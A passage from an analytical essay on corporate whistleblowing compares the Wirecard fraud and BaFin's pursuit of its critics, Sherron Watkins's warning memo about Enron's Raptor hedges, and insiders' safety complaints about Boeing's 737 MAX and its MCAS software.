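Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, received documents about Wirecard directly from an anonymous source in late January 2019. Bloomberg's *Wirecard whistleblower tipped off German regulator in early 2019* (2020) reported this from the finance ministry's written answers to lawmakers. The ministry did not disclose the contents or the exact date, so the documents may have reached BaFin before the first article appeared. BaFin began investigating both Wirecard and the short sellers within days, but it took more than a year to report the company to prosecutors for suspected market manipulation.

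BaFin moved much faster against the critics. Its executive director Elisabeth Roegele worked from 15 to 18 February on a ban on short selling Wirecard shares, and BaFin ordered it on the 18th, according to a law firm's summary of the parliamentary testimony, published by the shareholders' association SdK (2021). Germany had never before banned short selling in a single company's shares. In April BaFin filed criminal complaints against short sellers and *Financial Times* journalists.

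BaFin's stated reasons were that it had indications of market manipulation, including insider trading, and that it had to protect "market integrity". Part of the suspicion came from Wirecard. Its lawyer had told Munich prosecutors that journalists at the news agency Bloomberg were demanding millions of euros to hold back negative coverage, and the prosecutors passed this on to BaFin. The claim was false. *Finanzpolitischer Patriotismus*, Landgraf's commentary on the parliamentary inquiry, calls the connection between the prosecutors and BaFin "fatal".

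Other authorities had been more sceptical. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, said that financial stability did not require a ban. BaFin also asked the Frankfurt stock exchange's surveillance unit about halting all trading in Wirecard shares, and the unit advised against it. It also reviewed trading around the articles and found no clear evidence of wrongdoing, almost two months before BaFin filed its complaints, according to Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021).

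That review covered platforms with only about 59 per cent of that year's trading, which weakens it as evidence. BaFin told Bloomberg that it saw more data, including smaller short positions and reports of suspicious trades on foreign exchanges, but declined to say which of these had led to the complaints. It may well have had grounds to investigate some of the traders, but its grounds for pursuing the reporters are much harder to see. The Munich prosecutors dropped the case against the reporters in 2020.

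BaFin had reasons for its slowness too. It directly supervised only Wirecard's banking unit, not the parent company. The finance ministry held that the allegations in Asia were a matter for the authorities there. A BaFin spokeswoman said the agency could not ask law enforcement to take on Wirecard until early 2020, after auditors had weighed in. BaFin had its own trading data to use when it suspected traders, but thought it needed somebody else's findings before acting on suspicions about the accounts. It could therefore quickly accuse the people who said the accounts were false, while waiting more than a year for someone to check them.

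### What ESMA and the Bundestag found

ESMA, the European Union's securities markets authority, examined why the German system had missed the fraud. In Germany a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), checked companies' accounts first, and BaFin could take over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) found that this division of labour had failed in several ways:

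- FREP examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts but should have looked harder at allegations from whistleblowers and the media that came up during the examination.
- It did not select the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination, despite the warnings, and BaFin did not ask it to.
- BaFin did request an examination after the 2019 stories, but neither body extended it to third-party acquiring until October, although the press had raised serious allegations about that business early in the year.
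- FREP gave BaFin too little information about its work for BaFin to judge whether to take over, partly because of confidentiality rules.
- The two bodies disagreed about which of them was responsible for dealing with fraud.

Communication inside BaFin was also poor. ESMA found that the team responsible for accounts did not know about some relevant articles, even ones that had caused the share price to fall sharply, and did not hear of some complaints in time. An insider could therefore report to the right agency without the information reaching the staff who needed it.

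ESMA thought both bodies had adequate staff and resources, so a lack of money does not explain much. It was more worried about independence. BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before it acted. This gave the ministry a chance to intervene, though ESMA saw no concrete evidence that it had. Some members of BaFin's market-abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin lacked information about its employees' holdings. ESMA reviewed only financial reporting, so it did not assess the short-selling ban.

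ESMA partly supported BaFin's excuse. It agreed that BaFin and FREP saw a high threshold for notifying prosecutors, and that they may have lacked the powers to get the information they needed to meet it. But neither body needed new powers to consider press reports or to widen an examination already under way.

The Bundestag, the German parliament, held a broader inquiry and heard about 100 witnesses. Lawmakers blamed supervisory failures, "political cronyism and the longing for a digital national champion", and a siege mentality towards foreigners, according to BloombergQuint's *German siege mentality blamed for failures in Wirecard scandal*. That mentality would help to explain why officials so readily believed that a London newspaper and foreign traders were attacking a German success. Danyal Bayaz, a Green member of the committee, told Bloomberg that BaFin had wanted the ban "no matter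 what" and that he considered it illegal.

In their June 2021 report, lawmakers accused the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, and the auditor EY of numerous failings, according to MarketBeat's *German finance minister, auditors faulted in Wirecard probe* (2021). Scholz was running for chancellor that autumn, so his opponents had an interest in blaming him. But BaFin's own president, Felix Hufeld, also faulted the agency. Days before Wirecard went bankrupt, he called the affair a "complete disaster" and included BaFin among those responsible, though he still defended the ban. He announced his resignation in January 2021.

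### The missing cash

If Wirecard recorded a commission that no customer had paid, its accounts also had to show either cash received or a debt still owed. Unpaid debts attract attention, so the company eventually had to show cash. It said that its partners' commissions were in escrow accounts, which a trustee held on its behalf, first in Singapore and later in the Philippines. This gave Wirecard an excuse for why it could not spend the money or show it in its own bank account.

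In October 2019, days after the *Financial Times* published the spreadsheets, Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. Marsalek had overseen Project Tiger, but he did not oversee this audit. KPMG tried to trace the payments from customers through the partners to the escrow accounts, and asked for original records at each step. Partners did not cooperate, the former trustee did not supply the evidence, and documents arrived late or not at all.

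On 22 April 2020 Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet manipulation. In its report six days later, KPMG said it could not establish whether the third-party revenues for 2016 to 2018 existed, and that it had no adequate proof of about €1 billion in the escrow accounts. Both statements could be true if KPMG had not found a forged bank statement, but they gave investors opposite impressions. Cash is one of the easiest assets to verify, because the bank can confirm the balance, so a company that can't prove in six months that it has €1 billion in the bank probably doesn't have the money.

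EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for a decade. The *Financial Times* later reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from the trustee and Wirecard for the supposed balances in Singapore, without confirming them with the bank. In June 2020, after KPMG's report, EY sought confirmation from the two Philippine banks where the money was now supposed to be. They replied that the documents were fake and that Wirecard was not a customer.

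EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. Wirecard announced on 18 June that its auditor lacked sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of the balance sheet. It also said that lenders could terminate about €2 billion in loans if it did not have signed accounts. Braun resigned the next day. On 22 June the company admitted that the money probably did not exist, and three days later it filed for insolvency.

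### Short sellers, reporters and auditors

EY's refusal to sign was decisive at that moment, and Wirecard collapsed within a week. If EY had signed again, the lenders would have had no such reason to pull out, and Wirecard might have gone on for another year. But EY deserves limited credit, because it had signed many times before and asked the banks only after KPMG had publicly said that it couldn't find the money. Without KPMG, EY would quite possibly have accepted the trustee's documents again.

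The *Financial Times*' reporting led to KPMG's audit. Wirecard had resisted an outside audit of this kind through months of articles, and its supervisory board ordered one only after the newspaper published the internal spreadsheets. The newspaper and the auditors were both decisive, at different times. Reporters could show that the customers looked fictitious, but they could not make a bank confirm a balance or get the lenders to stop waiting. The auditors had the power to do both but for years did not use it.

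The short sellers have a weaker claim. Some had publicly accused Wirecard of wrongdoing since at least 2016, and they were right about the company when BaFin, EY and most bank analysts were wrong. Their strong incentive to look for fraud also made them easy to dismiss, because a short seller can profit from a false accusation if enough people believe it. Their warnings may have encouraged reporters to keep digging, but had not stopped the fraud after several years. From February to April 2019, the ban kept new short sellers from betting against the shares.

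Silicon Canals argues that without Kaur's call Marsalek would probably still be in his post, which seems too strong. McCrum had been writing sceptically about Wirecard since 2015, and a company that has to invent more cash every year runs a growing risk that a bank or lender will ask about it. But the call probably shortened the fraud considerably, since it led to the newspaper getting documents it had lacked. Steinhoff, who is far less well known, has as good a claim to credit for deciding to copy the mailbox.

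An anonymous tip to BaFin gives a rough idea of what might have happened if Gill and Kaur had gone to the regulator instead of the newspaper. BaFin received the documents in the same month that the newspaper published its first story. The newspaper's reporting led to an outside audit within nine months, while BaFin spent that time largely pursuing Wirecard's critics. The comparison is imperfect because the anonymous documents may have contained much less evidence than Gill's.

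### The Munich trials

Marsalek fled in June 2020 and, like Kurniawan, is still a fugitive. Braun has been in custody since July 2020, and his criminal trial opened in Munich in December 2022. His co-defendants are Wirecard's former chief accountant and Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran its Dubai business and is the prosecution's main witness. Prosecutors charged all three with fraud, misappropriating company assets, false accounting and market manipulation, and they face up to 15 years in prison, according to Finextra's *Ex-Wirecard chief Braun denies charges in fraud trial*.

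Braun says he was a victim. He maintains that the third-party business was real and that Marsalek and others diverted its profits, which would explain the missing cash. "I had no knowledge of counterfeiting or embezzlement," he told the court. Gill finds it absurd that a chief executive who presented himself as a visionary could have known so little about his own company.

The best evidence for Braun is the almost €1 billion that reached German accounts of four partners between 2016 and 2020, which he cites in his written response to the indictment, *Stellungnahme zur Anklage*. He argues that these payments show Bellenhaus lied when he testified that there was no third-party revenue from 2015 onward. Braun also complains that the Bundestag's inquiry never requested the records of any partner's account and that its report of more than 2,220 pages does not trace any payments.

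Payments into a partner's account prove that money moved, but not that it came from merchants' card transactions. Gill had come across suspected round-tripping in Asia, in which a company sends out its own money and brings it back disguised as income. Wirecard also lent its partners large sums. One of the four companies named in the filing, Centurion, shares its name with a subject of Rajah & Tann's inquiry, so Wirecard's own lawyers may have had questions about it two years before the collapse.

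The judges have rejected these arguments. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called Braun's theory speculation. He said that extensive investigation had produced no sign that the third-party business existed or that anyone had embezzled its profits, according to the news agency dpa's report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess*. Earlier, too, the court had seemed to find Bellenhaus convincing, in the view of the financial newspaper Börsen-Zeitung. Födisch also warned the defendants that, if convicted, they could have to forfeit what they had earned from the crime, almost €39 million for Braun and just over €6 million for Bellenhaus.

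Prosecutors also accuse Braun of manipulating the market with the announcement of 22 April 2020. According to the indictment, KPMG had handed over a finished draft of its report the day before, and Braun knew the announcement was misleading. This charge depends less on who invented the customers, because Braun could have read the draft even if his deputies had deceived him.

A civil court has already ruled against Braun. In September 2024 the Munich Regional Court ordered former board members to pay €140 million in damages plus interest, Baker McKenzie's *Germany* (2025) reports. They were Braun, the former finance chief Alexander von Knoop and the former product chief Susanne Steidl. The case concerned an unsecured $100 million loan and bonds bought from a supposed outsourcing business in Singapore months before the collapse, according to Finextra's *Wirecard executives landed with €140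 million damages bill in civil suit*.

The criminal court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, after more than 300 days of hearings, according to LKZ's *Wirecard* (2026). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reported that prosecutors will first say what sentences they want, and that Braun has asked for a full day for his closing statement.

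## Enron: a warning memo that stayed inside the company

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, in a memo that the company could collapse in an accounting scandal. She was largely right. Unlike Gill at Wirecard, she did not take her evidence to a newspaper, and the public learned of her memo only in January 2002, six weeks after Enron went bankrupt.

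Watkins was worried about deals between Enron and two private partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran both, so he had an interest on each side of every deal. Enron's directors twice waived the company's code of ethics in 1999 to allow this, because they thought extra checks would keep the deals fair. Fastow made more than $30 million from the partnerships.

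### How the Raptors hid losses

Enron owned stakes in technology and energy businesses and had to report a loss when their value fell. A company can protect itself with a hedge, in which an outsider agrees, for a price, to make up any fall in value. In 2000 Enron began hedging its stakes with four entities called Raptors. But *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) explains that the Raptors' main asset was Enron's own stock, or contracts to receive it. Powers, Troubh and Winokur were a committee of Enron's board. Winokur had been a director during the deals, so he took no part in judging the board's conduct.

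Under the accounting rules, Enron could treat a Raptor as a separate company if an independent investor controlled it, put in at least 3 per cent of its assets and kept that money at risk. LJM2 provided the money.

Suppose Enron owns a stake worth $100 million, and a Raptor holds 2 million Enron shares at $60 each. The Raptor promises to make up any fall in the stake's value. The stake drops to $40 million, so the Raptor owes Enron $60 million. Leaving aside LJM2's small investment, what Enron reports depends on its own share price:

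| Price of an Enron share | Value of the Raptor's shares | What the Raptor can pay | Loss Enron reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $120 million | $60 million | None |
| $25 | $50 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| $15 | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |

The real loss is $60 million in every row, and Enron's shareholders bear all of it, because the Raptor can pay only with Enron stock. The hedge also fails just as Enron's share price is falling, so the hidden losses reappear when they do the company the most harm. At $25 a share, Enron could hide the remaining $10 million by giving the Raptor another 400,000 shares. Similarly, when two Raptors could not pay what they owed in March 2001, Enron transferred contracts for more than $800 million of its own stock to the Raptors and so avoided reporting a loss of over $500 million.

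The Raptors supplied $532 million of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. LJM2 took very little risk for its profits. Watkins testified at a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, *The Financial Collapse of Enron--Part 3* (2002), that the joke at Enron was that heads Fastow wins, tails Enron loses. LJM2 put $30 million into one Raptor and got $41 million back in eight days, according to an LJM2 presentation that Representative John Dingell cited at the same hearing.

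### Earlier objectors

Several people had objected before Watkins. Vince Kaminski, who headed Enron's research group, advised against a forerunner of the Raptors in 1999. Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, moved Kaminski's group out of the department that checked deals for risk. Kaminski later testified that Skilling had complained about the group's analysts acting like police.

Jeffrey McMahon, the treasurer, reported to Fastow but also had to negotiate with him over LJM deals. In March 2000 he raised this conflict with Skilling. His notes for the meeting mention pressure to accept deals he thought were bad for shareholders, and the effect on bonuses. Skilling recalled discussing only McMahon's pay. McMahon soon accepted another post at Enron, and neither man told the board. His successor as treasurer, Ben Glisan, designed the first Raptor and shared in the profits of another Fastow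 partnership.

Jordan Mintz, the lawyer for Fastow's department, tried to get Skilling to sign the approval forms for LJM deals. Skilling told Congress he had understood that he didn't need to sign. Watkins disputed this because she had never known Enron to list someone's name on such a form without requiring that person's signature.

Other objectors faced Fastow directly. When Ray Bowen, another executive, complained about the partnerships, Fastow gave him what McMahon called a "high decibel grilling", and Watkins thought this made the subject off limits for everyone else. Mark Metts, a senior dealmaker, suggested in 2001 that Fastow was getting special treatment in the sale of a wind-power project. Fastow screamed at him over the phone, and within weeks Enron had demoted Metts and put him under Fastow's supervision, according to *Outside law firm probed complaints*, Graczyk's Associated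 Press report on the 2006 trial of Lay and Skilling.

Carl Bass worked for Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, in a group that ruled on difficult accounting questions. He objected to how Enron accounted for Fastow's vehicles. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Andersen had a financial reason to keep Enron happy: on top of its audit fees, it had billed the company $5.7 million for advice on the Fastow partnerships and a related entity.

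None of these people lost their jobs over their objections, as far as is known. But Kaminski, McMahon and Bass ended up further from the deals they had questioned, which made it harder for them to find out more. Most of the Enron executives among them had complained about Fastow's conflict of interest, not the accounts. McMahon told Watkins that he had not really raised accounting with Skilling.

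### The memo

Watkins was an auditor at Andersen for eight years before joining Enron in 1993. In June 2001 she started working for Fastow on a list of assets that Enron might sell. The hedged assets should have had a guaranteed price, but colleagues showed her figures in which the Raptors' losses came back to Enron. The Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million and could not pay. She understood the problem within three or four weeks.

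She testified that her colleagues explained this to her openly and without apparent concern, because they assumed that some accounting rule allowed it. The facts were fairly clear to the staff involved, but the approval of lawyers and auditors made them look legitimate.

Watkins did not go to Fastow or to Skilling, who was by then chief executive, because she thought she would lose her job and achieve nothing. On 14 August Skilling suddenly resigned and Lay took over again. Lay asked employees to submit questions before a staff meeting. Watkins wrote a one-page anonymous letter and dropped it in a box at headquarters the next day, according to Time's *What Did They Know And...When Did They Know It?*. In a passage quoted by Corporate Crime Reporter (2003), she wrote that to an outsider Enron seemed to be "hiding losses in a related company". She also wrote that she was "incredibly nervous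 that we will implode in a wave of accounting ...".

Before she met Lay, Watkins discussed her concerns with people who might correct or support her. James Hecker, a former mentor at Andersen, thought the accounting sounded wrong and passed her concerns on within the firm. Enron's chief risk officer, Rick Buy, said he would rather not see her memos. Rex Rogers, an Enron lawyer, asked how she could be right when Andersen and the law firm Vinson & Elkins had approved the deals.

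She met Lay on 22 August and urged him to find out who had lost the $700 million. She also asked him not to use Vinson & Elkins for any investigation, because it had worked on some of the deals. Lay promised to look into her concerns. He asked whether she had gone to the SEC or the press. When she said no, he asked her to give the company time to investigate, and she agreed. Around that time, he was telling the press that "there are no accounting issues", according to Salon's *Ken Lay* (2002).

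### Vinson & Elkins' review

Lay and Enron's general counsel, James Derrick, chose Vinson & Elkins anyway. Derrick said that they recognised the drawback but wanted a quick preliminary investigation from a firm that knew the deals. The firm set out the terms in its letter to him of 15 October 2001, which Baird and Picker (2002), in *Understanding Enron's Transactions II*, reprint for their law students:

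- It would not second-guess Andersen's accounting advice.
- It would not analyse each transaction in detail.
- It would interview only current Enron employees, apart from two Andersen partners.
- It would decide only whether Watkins had raised new facts that called for a broader investigation.

These terms made it very hard for the firm to find that she was right. She had argued that Enron accounted wrongly for facts its managers and auditors already knew, and had not claimed to know secret facts. "The point is the accounting treatment," she told Congress. An investigator who accepts the accounting and looks for new facts does not examine that argument.

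The firm's sources were not independent either. It got its documents mainly from the lawyer for Fastow's department. Apart from Watkins, it interviewed only very senior people, most of whom had a stake in the outcome. It cited Andersen's consultation with its technical experts in Chicago as reassuring, but Dingell told the hearing that Andersen's Houston office had approved the accounting treatment over Chicago's opposition.

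Even so, the lawyers noticed signs of the problem. They wrote that Enron stock supported the deals, that there was arguably no true "third party" and that someone would have to bear the Raptors' losses. They listed these points under "Potential Bad Cosmetics" because they would look bad in a newspaper or a lawsuit. They also learned from Fastow and the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, that LJM had already recovered at least its initial investment in each Raptor. Andersen said this was within the rules, and the terms of the lawyers' review did not allow them to question that judgment. They concluded that the facts did not warrant a wider investigation by independent lawyers and accountants.

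The firm had some grounds for caution. Watkins admitted that two of her most serious allegations, about a secret guarantee against losses and a cash fee to LJM, were based on rumour. Max Hendrick, a partner who worked on the review, later testified that he took it seriously and did not conduct a whitewash. Powers and colleagues agreed that Watkins had some facts wrong, but found that the review's outcome was "largely predetermined by the scope and nature of the investigation". They discovered the worst problems in the Raptors by examining the transactions closely with accounting advisers, as Watkins had wanted Lay to do.

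The review probably did more harm than good, because it reassured people who might otherwise have acted. The lawyers gave their findings to Lay in September and to the board's audit committee in early October. Enron had an audit committee, as Kleingarn had wanted for Wirecard, but the committee spent only about 10 to 15 minutes on each annual review of the LJM deals. It heard about Watkins's allegations from a law firm that had helped with those deals.

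### Fastow's attempt to have her dismissed

On 30 August Cindy Olson, the head of human resources, told Watkins that Fastow knew about her letter and wanted her fired and her computer seized. Olson let her move her files to a new laptop and delete whatever she liked from the old one before handing it over. Enron did not fire Watkins. It moved her out of Fastow's department, as she had asked, but Accountancy Age's *Profile* (2003) calls her new position a "non-job", and she struggled to find work to do.

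Someone at Enron had at least considered dismissing Watkins. On 24 August, two days after she met Lay, Carl Jordan of Vinson & Elkins emailed an Enron lawyer about how to handle her. He recommended recording that she had asked for the transfer, and summarised the risks of firing employees who report improper accounting, according to Fox News. Jordan (2001) warned that a dismissed employee might go to a government agency such as the SEC, which could cause problems even if the allegations had no merit.

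This email is better evidence of what the company feared than of what Lay intended. Companies often take legal advice before deciding what to do about a difficult employee, and Hendrick testified that the firm's review had found no sign that Enron sought retaliation. But no federal law specifically protected employees of listed companies who reported accounting fraud until Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The possibility that she would go to the SEC may therefore have protected her better than the law did, because the more certain a company is that an employee will never take their concerns outside it, the less it risks by firing them.

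### How Enron collapsed

Outsiders had become suspicious without seeing the memo. James Chanos, a short seller, began betting against Enron in late 2000 after reading its accounts, and in March 2001 *Fortune* asked whether its shares were overpriced. Enron's filings mentioned the partnerships too obscurely for readers to tell what the deals were for. Watkins had seen the same footnotes, but she also had the kind of information the sceptics lacked. She knew that Enron's stock backed the Raptors and that they were $700 million short.

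| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August 2001 | Watkins meets Lay |
| September | Enron terminates the Raptors |
| 15 October | Vinson & Elkins advises against a wider investigation |
| 16 October | Enron announces a $544 million charge and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, both linked to LJM2 |
| 17 October | The *Wall Street Journal* begins reporting on Fastow's partnerships; the SEC asks Enron for information |
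| 24 October | Enron replaces Fastow |
| 28 October | The board appoints the Powers committee |
| 31 October | The SEC's inquiry becomes a formal investigation |
| 8 November | Enron announces that it will restate its accounts back to 1997 |
| 28 November | Rating agencies cut Enron's debt to junk; Dynegy, a rival, abandons a rescue merger |
| 2 December | Enron files for bankruptcy |
| 14 January 2002 | Congressional investigators release the memo |

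The best argument that the memo mattered is that it might have prompted Lay to terminate the Raptors, which led to the October announcement. Representative Bart Stupak suggested at the hearing that the write-down resulted from Watkins's efforts. But Powers and colleagues attributed the termination to the falling value of the investments, which had made the Raptors' debts impossible to fix. The memo may have brought the decision forward a little.

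Enron's shares closed at about $33 on the day of the announcement, roughly where they had opened. They fell sharply after the *Journal* described Fastow's role and the SEC's inquiry became public. As at Wirecard, journalists got the board to ask questions it could have asked much earlier. The directors asked Fastow how much he had made from LJM only after the press reports appeared, although their own procedures called for a review of his pay.

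Lenders and trading partners then pulled out, and Enron collapsed. The company depended on their confidence, and some of its debts fell due early if its credit rating dropped too low. Watkins called the result "an old-fashioned run on the bank". The write-down would probably have led creditors to ask hard questions even without the *Journal*'s reporting or the SEC's inquiry, though perhaps months later. Enron might have survived in some form if the creditors had stayed, so their withdrawal seems to have been decisive, and the journalists and the SEC made it happen sooner.

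The Powers committee first contacted Watkins on 13 December, after Enron had gone bankrupt. PBS NewsHour's *Enron Memo Warned of Financial Troubles* (2002) reported that congressional investigators found the memo while searching Enron's documents. The publicity made it "very hard for Enron to let me go", she told Accountancy Age.

### Was Watkins a whistleblower?

James Greenwood, who chaired the hearing, said that Watkins was "not a whistleblower in the conventional sense". He meant it as praise, because he saw her as a loyal employee trying to save her company. His colleague Cliff Stearns made the same point, noting that she still worked there. But Dingell called her a whistleblower, and she was one on Near and Miceli's definition, because she reported wrongdoing to Lay, who had the power to act on it.

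The criticism that she did nothing to warn investors is harder to answer. She told Congress that going to the SEC or the press would have brought Enron down sooner, before it had a chance to correct its accounts calmly. She also said that 20,000 employees depended on the company. Billy Tauzin, the full committee's chairman, thought she had shown a better kind of corporate loyalty, one that included shareholders and investors. But people who bought Enron shares in the eight weeks between her meeting with Lay and the October announcement had no way of knowing what she knew, and they lost almost all the money they put in.

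Watkins sold shares and options in August and October for about $47,000. At the trial in 2006, she admitted that this was improper, and Skilling's lawyer pointed out that she had since earned $20,000 to $30,000 for each of about 50 speeches (Mulligan, 2006, *Whistle Blower Recounts Enron Tale*). These are fair criticisms of her conduct, but they have little bearing on her claims about the Raptors, because the Powers committee confirmed her main concerns by examining the transactions themselves.

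Lay's lawyers used Watkins's memo in his defence, arguing that he had responded well by meeting her, ordering an investigation and granting her transfer. The jury convicted both Lay and Skilling. Lay died before sentencing, so the court vacated his conviction.

Watkins had reasons to trust Lay in August. He had just replaced the chief executive she distrusted, and he had invited employees to bring him their concerns. Her silence outside the company is much harder to defend after 16 October, when she learned that Andersen had helped to review its own work. She still went back to Lay, and at the end of October she urged him to restate the accounts and meet senior SEC officials. The SEC was already investigating by then, so going to the agency in August would have made far more difference.

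## Boeing: safety complaints before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

Insiders at Boeing mostly objected to choices that protected a production schedule and a sales promise. Many managers took part in those choices, and no founder or executive controlled the company as Braun did Wirecard. Safety complaints are also harder to settle than fraud complaints, because competent engineers can disagree about whether a small gap between two fuselage sections matters, while a bank can confirm that an account is empty. Prosecutors also charged Boeing with misleading its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration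 (FAA).

The fullest account of the MAX is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA, but it relies heavily on internal emails and recorded interviews.

### How Boeing's employees check Boeing's aircraft

The FAA must approve a new design before airlines can use it. It has too few specialists to check everything, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to manufacturers. Since 2009 large companies have done this work under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization:

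1. The FAA authorises the company to act on its behalf.
2. The company appoints some of its own employees as the FAA's representatives, or designees, and manages them. Boeing had about 1,500.
3. The FAA decides which checks to hand over. It is supposed to keep those on anything new or critical to safety.
4. Boeing's engineers show that a part meets the rules, and a designee decides whether they are right.
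5. The FAA reviews the designees' work, concentrating on the riskiest items, and issues the certificate.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

Under the previous system, the FAA appointed engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. One engineer who worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that designees had known they would lose their livelihood if they did not make the decisions the FAA would make. The new programme put Boeing's managers between the designees and the FAA's specialists. This spared the agency many queries but made it harder for a worried designee to talk to anyone there.

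Delegation does not by itself make flying dangerous. Aviation authorities around the world use it, and American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. But designees have a conflict of interest, because they represent the FAA while Boeing pays and supervises them. Rosendorff was in a similar position at Theranos, where he was legally responsible for the laboratory but depended on Holmes for his job. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39 per cent of the designees who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. Two senior managers of the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they had known about the survey but did not think pressure was a significant problem.

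### What the designees knew about MCAS

The committee found four occasions on which designees knew something important about the MAX that the FAA did not:

| When | What designees knew | What they or Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Colleagues feared that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training | A designee approved describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system |
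| 2015 to 2018 | A Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic" | At least four designees knew, and none told the FAA |
| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had trouble countering it | A designee questioned this; Boeing made minor adjustments and decided that MCAS met its requirements |
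| 2017 | An alert that should warn pilots when two sensors disagree did not work on most of the fleet | A designee agreed to wait until 2020 for the repair |

In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to respond to such a failure within four seconds. But no rule specifically required designees to pass on the simulator result, and Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents that recorded it. Boeing also disputed the committee's account of the 2013 decision, saying the team had only agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, Boeing would use the name internally and describe the software differently to outsiders.

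Another designee asked what would happen if MCAS received false readings from its sensor. Together, this question and the one about repeated activation described the failure that brought down both aircraft. Colleagues explained both concerns away, and neither reached the FAA. The designees had raised them inside Boeing, although their role was to watch for problems on the FAA's behalf. No one can know what the FAA would have done with the information, but it would at least have had a reason to take back some of the checks on MCAS.

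Boeing had a strong financial reason to play down the software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million.

### Ed Pierson and the 737 factory

Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembles the 737. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme, to say that the workforce was exhausted and people were bypassing established procedures to stay on schedule. Thirty-eight unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory. Pierson wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane" and recommended stopping the production line until staff had caught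 up.

Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before the schedule and that Boeing was trying to give people time off. Pierson waited more than five weeks for a meeting. When he told Campbell that the military would halt an operation in that condition, Campbell answered, by Pierson's account, that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing went on raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52. Pierson retired in August, years earlier than he had planned. He left voluntarily and complained of being ignored, not of being punished.

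After the first crash he tried several times to reach Boeing's lead investigator and then wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. A company lawyer discussed his concerns with him in January 2019. On 19 February he wrote to every member of the board and asked them to pass the information to the accident investigators. None of them replied, and the second crash happened 19 days after he wrote.

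Boeing's directors had the votes to remove Muilenburg and, by then, a detailed letter from Pierson, a former senior manager. They are harder to excuse than the directors of Theranos or Wirecard, who lacked either the power to act or the information. In the Boeing directors' defence, Pierson had described a disorderly factory but could not point to a defect in any particular aircraft.

He then sent three letters to the FAA, three to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and one to the transportation secretary. The FAA did not interview him until after members of Congress had pressed the agency's head about his letters at a public hearing in December 2019. Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had added quality checks and already dealt with some of Pierson's concerns.

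Pierson was right about the factory. In September 2018 the *Seattle Times* reported that the plant was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule. There is much less evidence that its condition caused the crashes. The faulty sensor in the Indonesian crash was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before. In the Ethiopian crash, Ethiopia's accident bureau blamed electrical faults that dated from production, but the NTSB thought that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. Whatever made the sensors fail, MCAS was dangerous because it relied on a single sensor, and Pierson had known nothing about its design.

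### Curtis Ewbank and the rejected safety feature

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, raised a concern closer to the design problem. He had argued for giving the MAX synthetic airspeed, which Boeing's 787 already had. Aircraft normally measure their speed from air pressure in small tubes on the nose. If these fail, a synthetic system estimates the speed from other data, including satellite positioning and the angle at which the wing meets the air. It can therefore also help reveal a fault in the angle sensor, which failed in both crashes.

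Internal documents support much of Ewbank's story. In February 2013 a Boeing technical pilot warned that making the feature standard would probably jeopardise the goal of avoiding simulator training. In March 2014 an internal paper on accidents in which pilots lost control recommended it for the 737. Ewbank said that engineers proposed it to managers three times and that the managers rejected it because of cost and training. In a 2020 letter to the Senate's commerce committee, he wrote that his manager had told him in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX programme, said he learned of the proposal only from the press.

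Ewbank filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after the crashes, and newspapers reported it that October. He wrote that "the fear of retaliation is high" despite official assurances. He also alleged that Boeing had hidden data on in-flight incidents from Europe's aviation regulator. The House committee repeated this allegation without confirming it.

The feature might have given the Indonesian crew another clue, but it would probably not have saved the Ethiopian flight, whose pilots diagnosed the sensor failure correctly and still lost control. In December 2022 Congress required Boeing to fit the MAX with a synthetic check on the angle-of-attack sensors and a way to silence false alarms, which was close to what the 2014 paper had recommended.

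### What grounded the MAX

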